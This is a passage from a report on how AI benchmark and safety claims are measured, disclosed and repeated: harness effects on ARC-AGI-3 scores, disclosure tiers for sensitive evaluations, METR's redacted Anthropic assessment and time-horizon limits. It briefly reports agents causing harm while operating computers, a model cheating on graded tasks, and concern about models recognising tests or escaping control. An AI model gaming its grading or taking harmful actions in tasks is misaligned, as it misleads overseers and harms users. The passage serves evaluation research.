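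News outlets widely repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which looks like a nearly thirteenfold rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold rise. The mistake was avoidable, since Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower figure on launch day and explained both harnesses.

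Comparing even the corrected pair of scores assumes that both came from the same harness. In July, OpenAI said the harness dropped old messages, while in September, ARC Prize said the model's notes lasted for a whole game. These may be two descriptions of the same software. But if ARC Prize changed it in between, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from the harness. The code is public, so readers could check if each score were listed with an exact version number.

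Readers can't make the comparison in the other harness, because the September announcement has no adapter score for Sol or Opus 5. If Sol gained proportionally as much on the hidden games as on the public ones, it would have scored about 22%, still far behind Astra.

The missing score for Opus 5 matters more. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own general-purpose harness. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the score is probably for the public games, since outsiders can't access the hidden ones. If these results hold up, though, the gap between 99.9% and 30.2% comes mostly from whether a model has good software around it.

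Astra's lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness is better established, but its size is uncertain. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, so its lead is about 25 points rather than the 32 its best score would suggest. The two companies may also mean different things by "high".

### An earlier case: o3

OpenAI's presentation of its o3 model in December 2024 had some of the same problems. o3 scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, when Epoch put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that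 Epoch had kept back a separate set to check results.

The setup received less attention than the funding. The 25% came from OpenAI's own demonstration, and the figures below 2% came from Epoch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows how much computation could vary for the same model. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024. The larger run used 172 times as much computation.

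In April 2025 ARC Prize added a note that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The December FrontierMath figure probably came from the earlier version too. A customer who ran the released model on FrontierMath and got less than 25% would not have refuted that figure, because the checkpoint had changed and the setup very likely had too. But the figure was also a poor guide to the product customers could buy. Labeling the figure with something like "unreleased version, OpenAI's own setup" would have warned them.

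### Why safety tests change the answer

ARC Prize wants to compare models, but a test for dangerous capability has a different aim. It should find the best result that a determined user could get. If S(h) is a model's score in harness h, and S* is the highest score in any harness that such a user could build or buy, then, leaving aside chance and grading errors,

S(h) ≤ S*

A high score in any harness shows that the model has the capability, while a low score shows only that this particular harness didn't elicit it. The more effort the testers put into elicitation, the stronger the evidence a low score gives that the model lacks the capability.

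Suppose the public ARC-AGI-3 games measured a dangerous skill, and OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 25%. Sol's score of 13.3% in the official harness would not have triggered those safeguards, but its score of 38.3% with two settings that any customer can switch on would have.

More reasoning effort might not have revealed the problem. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the top three effort levels, in increasing order of effort. A tester who saw those shrinking gains might have concluded that the model was close to its limit, but it scored over 98% at the same three levels in the adapter. A score that levels off as one setting increases may still rise a great deal when another changes.

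Chollet's rule also excludes some setups that a safety test should include, because an attacker with one target doesn't need software that works on anything else. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize has good reason to care about the 0%, because it wants to measure general ability, but somebody who had to defend the familiar game would care about the 97.1%.

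Nobody can try every harness, but testers can at least report which setups they tried, how much time and money they spent, and the best score they reached. Readers can then judge whether a likely attacker would have more resources. A score of 5% is weak evidence of safety if it comes only from the standard script, but much better evidence if a skilled team has spent a month trying to raise it.

The test setup also includes safeguards. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards to measure Astra's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and reported a success rate of 42.4% on a benchmark called ExploitGym. That setup is right for a claim about capability, but not for a claim about the public version, which OpenAI says refuses to write even a demonstration attack.

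A claim about how a model ordinarily behaves needs a result from the setup people use. OpenAI's launch page reports how often agents caused harm while operating a computer in two setups. In a generic harness without extra protections, which OpenAI chose "for a fair comparison" with rivals, the rate was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. With Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Astra's rate was about a ninth of Sol's without Auto-review but over two-fifths of it with Auto-review.

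A company that runs its agents in Codex with Auto-review should look at the second pair of figures, while a developer who builds an agent without such protection should look at the first. Neither pair estimates how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because OpenAI selected tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. The page also gives rates for rival models, such as 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only in the generic harness, so these rates don't show how those models compare with Astra once each company's own protections are on.

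The same choice could explain the disagreement in the invented example. Suppose the developer counted its 188 refusals in its own chat app, where the model has hidden instructions to be cautious, and the outsider counted 178 using the API without those instructions. The 94% figure is the better headline for a claim about people who use the app, while 89% is better for a claim about what somebody could get out of the model. Even 89% may be too favourable, because the outsider didn't try to get round the refusals.

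### What would settle the dispute

In September ARC Prize promised to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and to label each one. By late November its testing policy covered both, but with the weaker wording that the foundation "may report" those results. The policy also still limits each test run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, and the cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize published those costs, so it met Chollet's condition. But a company whose model was tested under the limit could reasonably ask whether a bigger budget would have raised its score.

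Part of the disagreement is over whether a model's memory between moves counts as part of the model, which depends on what the publisher wants to claim, not on evidence. For a ranking of models, the headline number should come from the common harness. For a claim about what customers can achieve, it should come from a test with the provider's features, with the common-harness score in the same sentence. For example, OpenAI could have written that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% in the harness ARC Prize uses to compare models. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the relevant figure is the highest score anyone has obtained by any means.

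Neither score would justify calling Astra an AGI. ARC Prize declined to call it one even at 99.9%, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

The factual part of the dispute would be fairly easy to resolve. ARC Prize could switch on retained reasoning and compaction one at a time, and repeat each run to see how much the scores vary. Its public configuration files should show whether the Standard harness gave Claude's interface anything it didn't give OpenAI's. Most usefully, ARC Prize could test Sol and Opus 5 on the hidden games with their own providers' general features. If Opus 5 also came close to 100%, ARC-AGI-3 could no longer rank it against Astra in the providers' setups, only in the Standard harness.

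## What can be claimed when the evidence cannot be published

ARC Prize publishes the code of its harness, so outsiders with enough money could settle much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra's score. Many safety claims can't be checked this way. Suppose the 200 prompts in the invented example ask for help with nerve agents, and the 12 replies the developer counted as failures contain usable instructions. The developer can't responsibly publish the prompts or the replies, so outsiders can't rerun the test and have to decide how much to trust a 94% refusal rate without seeing the evidence.

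### Reasons for secrecy, and its price

The best reason to withhold evidence is that it could help someone cause harm, as could the prompts for a chemical-weapons test, the techniques that got the model to answer, and the answers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in 2024 that giving outsiders access can also put trade secrets, protections against misuse and people's private data at risk.

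These reasons may justify secrecy, but they don't make the hidden claim more likely to be true. A reader can accept that the nerve-agent prompts must stay secret and still not know whether the grader missed half the failures. Giving hidden results as much weight as open ones would also give developers an incentive to hide weak evidence. Discounting hidden results removes that incentive, though it is unfair to a developer that has good evidence and a good reason to keep it secret.

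In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz shares the concern of Vishwarupe and colleagues that the most important claims are the hardest to check. His example is that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says nobody outside them could have reproduced or verified what happened.

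Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts those incidents with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but a refusal rate has no such self-contained evidence. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable. That would work for many tests, but not for the nerve-agent prompts.

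### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting authors keep dangerous material secret if they claim less. This is only a proposal, and it covers only papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference.

Authors would first list their safety claims. For each claim, they would state its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, the level of disclosure they want, and any uncertainty from limited access or from differences between the test and real use. The scope statement would name the model version, the environment, the parts of the system that were running (such as monitoring or human review), and the known sources of error. A claim without an adequate scope statement would count as "scope-limited", however much else the authors disclosed.

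| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release doesn't materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or substitutes for it, model version, and instructions for a rerun | Full ordinary empirical support |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary, reasons for the redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered | Strong but qualified support |
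| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public statement of the claim, the reasons for the restriction, and why neither other tier is possible | Context or description only |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the principle behind the restricted tier "right-scaling", or limiting a conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. In the invented example, a developer that let a panel examine its nerve-agent prompts, replies and grading could cite the 94% as evidence for its safeguards, with the panel's caveats. If it refused to show anyone this material, it could still mention the test as background but couldn't use the result to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

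The proposal is less clear about commercial secrets. The conditions for leaving the public tier don't include harm to a company's competitive position, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues list "proprietary but non-hazardous evaluation pipelines" among the material a reviewer might examine confidentially. A company could use this ambiguity to keep a lot of material from the public. The panel could object, since its job includes checking that the material is sensitive enough for controlled disclosure.

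The panel's five to seven members would serve for three years and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each submission. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per paper and would limit the pilot to five papers per cycle. Their main text restricts membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, but an appendix contradicts this by also allowing evaluators such as METR, provided no single developer supplies most of their funding.

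The worked example concerns a made-up model tested on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The made-up paper claims that the model stays below a danger threshold, and the panel finds this "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the testers gave the model no agent software, and nobody checked whether the model recognised the test.

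That verdict seems generous. If the 8% held for the full set, the grader would have disagreed with people on about 190 prompts, and the threshold calculation doesn't account for this. A low score without agent software also shows little about what a determined user could get out of the model. Readers can at least see these problems from the panel's statement.

### The five objections

Vishwarupe and colleagues require release only for the public tier. They point out that experts already review secret material in medical ethics boards, classified research and the handling of software vulnerabilities. Where qualified reviewers exist, this is a good answer to the objection that the most important safety evidence is too sensitive to release. For evidence that even reviewers can't see, the proposal allows only the weaker claim.

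They also consider the objection that AI companies don't need a conference's approval to influence governments. They reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that company publications lack, and that regulators recognise the difference. However, the claim that a model is safe enough to release usually appears in the developer's system card or risk report, which no conference reviews.

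The same problem weakens their answer to the worry that strict rules would drive companies away. They argue that companies already combine public reports, redactions and disclosure to trusted outsiders, and that if a company can't meet even the controlled tier, that "is information about the claim". But readers get that information only if they hear about the failure. A company that never submits the paper doesn't reveal whether it could have met the standard.

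Another objection is that a reproducible test may provide little evidence about a deployed model, which faces different users and deliberate attacks. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that reproducibility doesn't remove this uncertainty. They want the scope statement to make it traceable, so that readers can't mistake an offline test for evidence about live use.

Finally, a confidential panel might leak secrets or come under the influence of the companies it reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose safeguards including fixed terms, access logs, public reasons for each tier, and recusal for anyone who has worked with the submitting authors in the past five years. They also admit that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies. Strict recusal would leave even fewer, so it would protect the panel's independence but remove some of its expertise.

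### What a report can disclose safely

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the documents that developers do publish. It is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 questions in six groups, though some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and AI graders.

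| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat the test addresses, any result that would confirm or rule out concern, and an example item with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of items, how the developer scored them and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
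| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed and how the developer recruited them, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable and what replaced it |
| Interpretation | Conclusions and the evidence for them, what would prove them wrong, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements |

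Few of these answers would help anyone make a weapon. The developer in the invented example could say that it used 200 single-message prompts, that two chemists agreed on 190 of the verdicts, and that it had three days to study the results before release, without revealing any of the prompts.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. They mark the questions most likely to raise this problem, but developers may use the same procedure for other questions if they reasonably believe disclosure would be against the public interest.

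Outsiders can also use STREAM as a rubric for scoring published reports, which McCaslin and colleagues illustrate with a stylised report rather than a real company's. A high score would mean that the report described its tests well. STREAM deliberately leaves it to others to judge whether the tests were good or the model was safe. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that even a very detailed report may not let others rerun a test that used a private version of the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their claim inventory to fit with STREAM, so a developer could use STREAM's questions for the public details and the tiers to limit the conclusion.

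### Checking a test nobody else can see

When test items are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer changed them after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash can help. It is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. In the invented example, the developer could publish the hash of its 200 prompts before the test. An auditor who later received the file could recompute the hash to confirm that the prompts were the same. The developer should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the file's contents.

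This procedure wouldn't show that the prompts were any good. It also wouldn't stop a developer from publishing hashes for ten sets of prompts and then showing the auditor only the set with the best result. The auditor would need to know how many sets the developer had committed to and what happened to the others.

Running the test can also be a problem, because the developer may not want to hand over its model and the evaluator may not want to hand over its questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can run secret questions on a secret model without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model. That would make it harder to leak the questions or tamper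 with the run. Someone would still have to judge whether the questions measured the right thing.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best recent test of these ideas is a study of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Researchers from METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon measure, carried it out between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

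According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

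METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several figures from the assessment have circulated, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2×, possibly 1.3× to 3× | How fast Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's overall judgement |
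| 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) | Growth in the models' scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | A statistical estimate that includes unreleased models |
| 1.4× | Acceleration in benchmark scores when the analysis includes models from all developers | An alternative version of the estimate |
| About 80% | The share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | METR's guess, with substantial uncertainty |
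| About 12× | How much more productive staff said they were with the best internal model | Informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence |

The 95% interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty in the 1.9× estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4× may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

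The 80% figure is also easy to misread. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was more certain in ruling out one alternative explanation for the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

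### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions.

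METR put this information at the top of its report. A table further down lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and notes in the text describe other redactions. METR says these descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. It also admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

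Explaining a redaction is much better than leaving it unexplained, because readers can then tell which conclusions to treat with caution, even though they can't check them. For example, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. METR said that its understanding of them had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in its conclusion, so a forecast that relied heavily on that conclusion would be fragile.

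The acceleration itself has more public support. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had already given a figure of 1.7×. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. A reader who distrusted everything METR saw in private would still have some reason to think that progress had sped up, although the 1.7× is Anthropic's own figure.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

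The roadmap argument is serious, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks that METR was studying. But the redactions it supports also served Anthropic's commercial interests, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. METR's account of what it could and couldn't discuss helps them see the extent of the problem, but doesn't let them judge whether each redaction was necessary.

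METR's companion review shows that secrecy can affect a conclusion as well as its evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) uses that review to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled its research speed. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup slightly under twofold, and it thought the real figure was probably lower still, but it also considered more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

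A developer that has to withhold its evidence can usually still say how sure it is. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, so it wasn't false, but it omitted the admission that the figure might be on the other side of the threshold. Publishing that uncertainty would probably not have given competitors a roadmap.

### What an outside body's word is worth

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure outside evaluations are useful, now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The distinction between access and evidence matters for the tiers proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues, because controlled disclosure lets a qualified person see the evidence but can't make ambiguous evidence clear. METR had more access than almost any outside group and still arrived at a range of 1.3 to 3.

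An evaluator's endorsement should change a reader's mind only to the extent that the evaluator would have been less likely to give it if the claim were false. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(endorse | claim true) / P(endorse | claim false)

In an invented example, a reader thinks a safety claim is 70% likely to be true, and an evaluator endorses 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The evaluator's endorsement raises the reader's confidence to about 88%. If the evaluator endorsed every claim, the reader's confidence would stay at 70%, no matter how much unpublished evidence the evaluator had read.

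An endorsement can also be weaker evidence when the developer controls whether it is published. Suppose the developer asks three such evaluators, who judge independently, and publishes only a favourable review. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one evaluator endorses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A reader who knew about this practice should be only about 78% confident in the claim after seeing a favourable review. Readers therefore need to know how many evaluators the developer asked and whether it could block their reports.

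Anthropic gives evaluators different levels of access and freedom to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

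METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, where six of its researchers have access close to that of employees. Anthropic can't block METR's assessments and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment was separate from this programme, and Anthropic's redaction rights over it were much broader. A future METR report under the new rules should therefore deserve more trust than that assessment, other things being equal.

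METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which gives readers some reason to take its endorsements seriously. In its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

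Even so, evaluators depend on the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic and possible conflicts of interest. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by refusing payment, but this kind of work requires access that only the company can grant. The company also supplies the data, so an evaluator may be unable to tell what is missing. In an updated version of its February review, METR said it had tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, but had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

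Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Hiding the evidence makes this worse, because other researchers can't see the methods and so can't improve them.

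An outside body's confirmation therefore supports some claims better than others. If AISI read the 200 nerve-agent prompts in the invented example and confirmed that the model had refused 188, readers could reasonably accept the count, because any competent chemist with the same files should reach nearly the same answer. But equally competent people who saw the same files as METR might well have chosen a different number from its estimate of a twofold acceleration. Most of the METR staff who worked on the estimate agreed, according to Brinsa, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. A careful summary would attribute the estimate to METR, give the range of 1.3 to 3, and mention that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

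## Whether stated limits reach the reader: METR's time horizon

METR's assessment of Anthropic opened with an account of its redactions and gave a wide range for its main estimate. Even when a publisher does this, other people can still repeat the number without its limits. METR is familiar with this problem from its chart of "time horizons", which compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. METR has also written at length about what the chart can't show, so the chart is a good test of whether stated limits reach readers.

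### How METR computes a time horizon

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon from a set of tasks, the time people take to do them, and a record of which ones the model can do. The tasks range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

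*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures how long tasks take people. METR recruits software engineers, typically collects about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For example, if two engineers succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an arithmetic mean would give. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

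Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are fitted to that model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

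METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the horizon for an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58. The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 28% chance on a 24-hour one, so its chance of success declines gradually with task length, with no sharp drop at 4 hours 49 minutes.

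The hours on METR's time horizon chart measure how long tasks take people. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in minutes, and METR's calculation doesn't include the time the model took. People often misread the horizon as how long an AI can work alone. For example, Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week* explains it as how long an AI system will keep working before it gets lost, gets stuck or needs help.

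The chart also doesn't show how a model's risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses tens of thousands of METR's recorded runs, argues that a curve of success against task length can't reveal this. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to measure it. Even then, the reanalysis relies on assumptions that researchers can't verify from METR's data, for instance that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

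The 50% is also easy to misread. It largely reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance of success on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

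### Kwa's reply to critics and enthusiasts

Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, set out its limits in a January 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. He still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision or drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

Kwa quantifies many of the limits, which makes the note much more useful than a standard paragraph of caveats. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Earlier intervals extended by a factor of about two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but he still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last one.

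Time horizons also differ greatly by domain. METR applied the same method to other kinds of work and found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A reduction of that size would cut Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to between 3 and 7 minutes. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should be a decent guide to the hours involved. Kwa says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

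Kwa warns against handing a model every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon. Kwa thinks that would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length, and METR had 228 tasks across all lengths. It would also require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, and METR would have to put the model's 99% horizon at zero.

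Very long horizons have no clear meaning yet. None of METR's tasks at the time involved talking with a person, so Kwa can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback an employee gets from a manager.

Kwa defends the study's conclusion about the trend. The original study found that horizons doubled every six to seven months, and by extrapolation they would reach one month of human work (167 hours) in 2030. Errors in a single model's horizon hardly affect that trend, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. For example, it makes little difference whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was half a second or three seconds. Kwa includes an objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times. If METR's estimates for those tasks are systematically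 wrong, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Few replies to critics are this specific about which claim still holds, and readers can check that claim against later results. The 2030 date already looks too late. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Anthropic released that model a month after Kwa's note. If horizons doubled every six to seven months from 12 hours, they would reach 167 hours in the first half of 2028. Even from 5 hours, they would reach that length by about the beginning of 2029.

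### A flattened curve and a model that cheated

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, also published by METR, Alexander Barry described a mistake in the time horizon calculation in March 2026. The curve-fitting program had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β², which made the curves slightly too shallow. Most tasks lie below a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

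Barry then checked how much other defensible choices would matter. He thinks the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published intervals already allow for it. Those intervals don't allow for the choices in the table, whose effects he estimates for recent models.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
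|---|---|---|
| Fitting a different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Using only the tasks METR has kept private | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |

Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 40% drop in the table came almost entirely from five public tasks on AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Barry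 suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so Barry's results suggest that the analysis probably overestimated them. A reader who sees only "12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66" might think that an error was equally likely in either direction. Barry also found that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within the published intervals, but this is weak reassurance when the top of the interval is 13 times the bottom.

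Grading can matter even more. In June 2026, METR reported three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success because the scoring program passed it, or leave it out. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, a wider spread than the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. Readers therefore need to know the scoring rule to interpret any of the three figures.

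By then the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new tasks and estimates that supersede the older figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

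### What outsiders found in METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They estimated each task's difficulty for an AI using data from 26 AIs and all 228 tasks, and allowed the relationship to be nonlinear.

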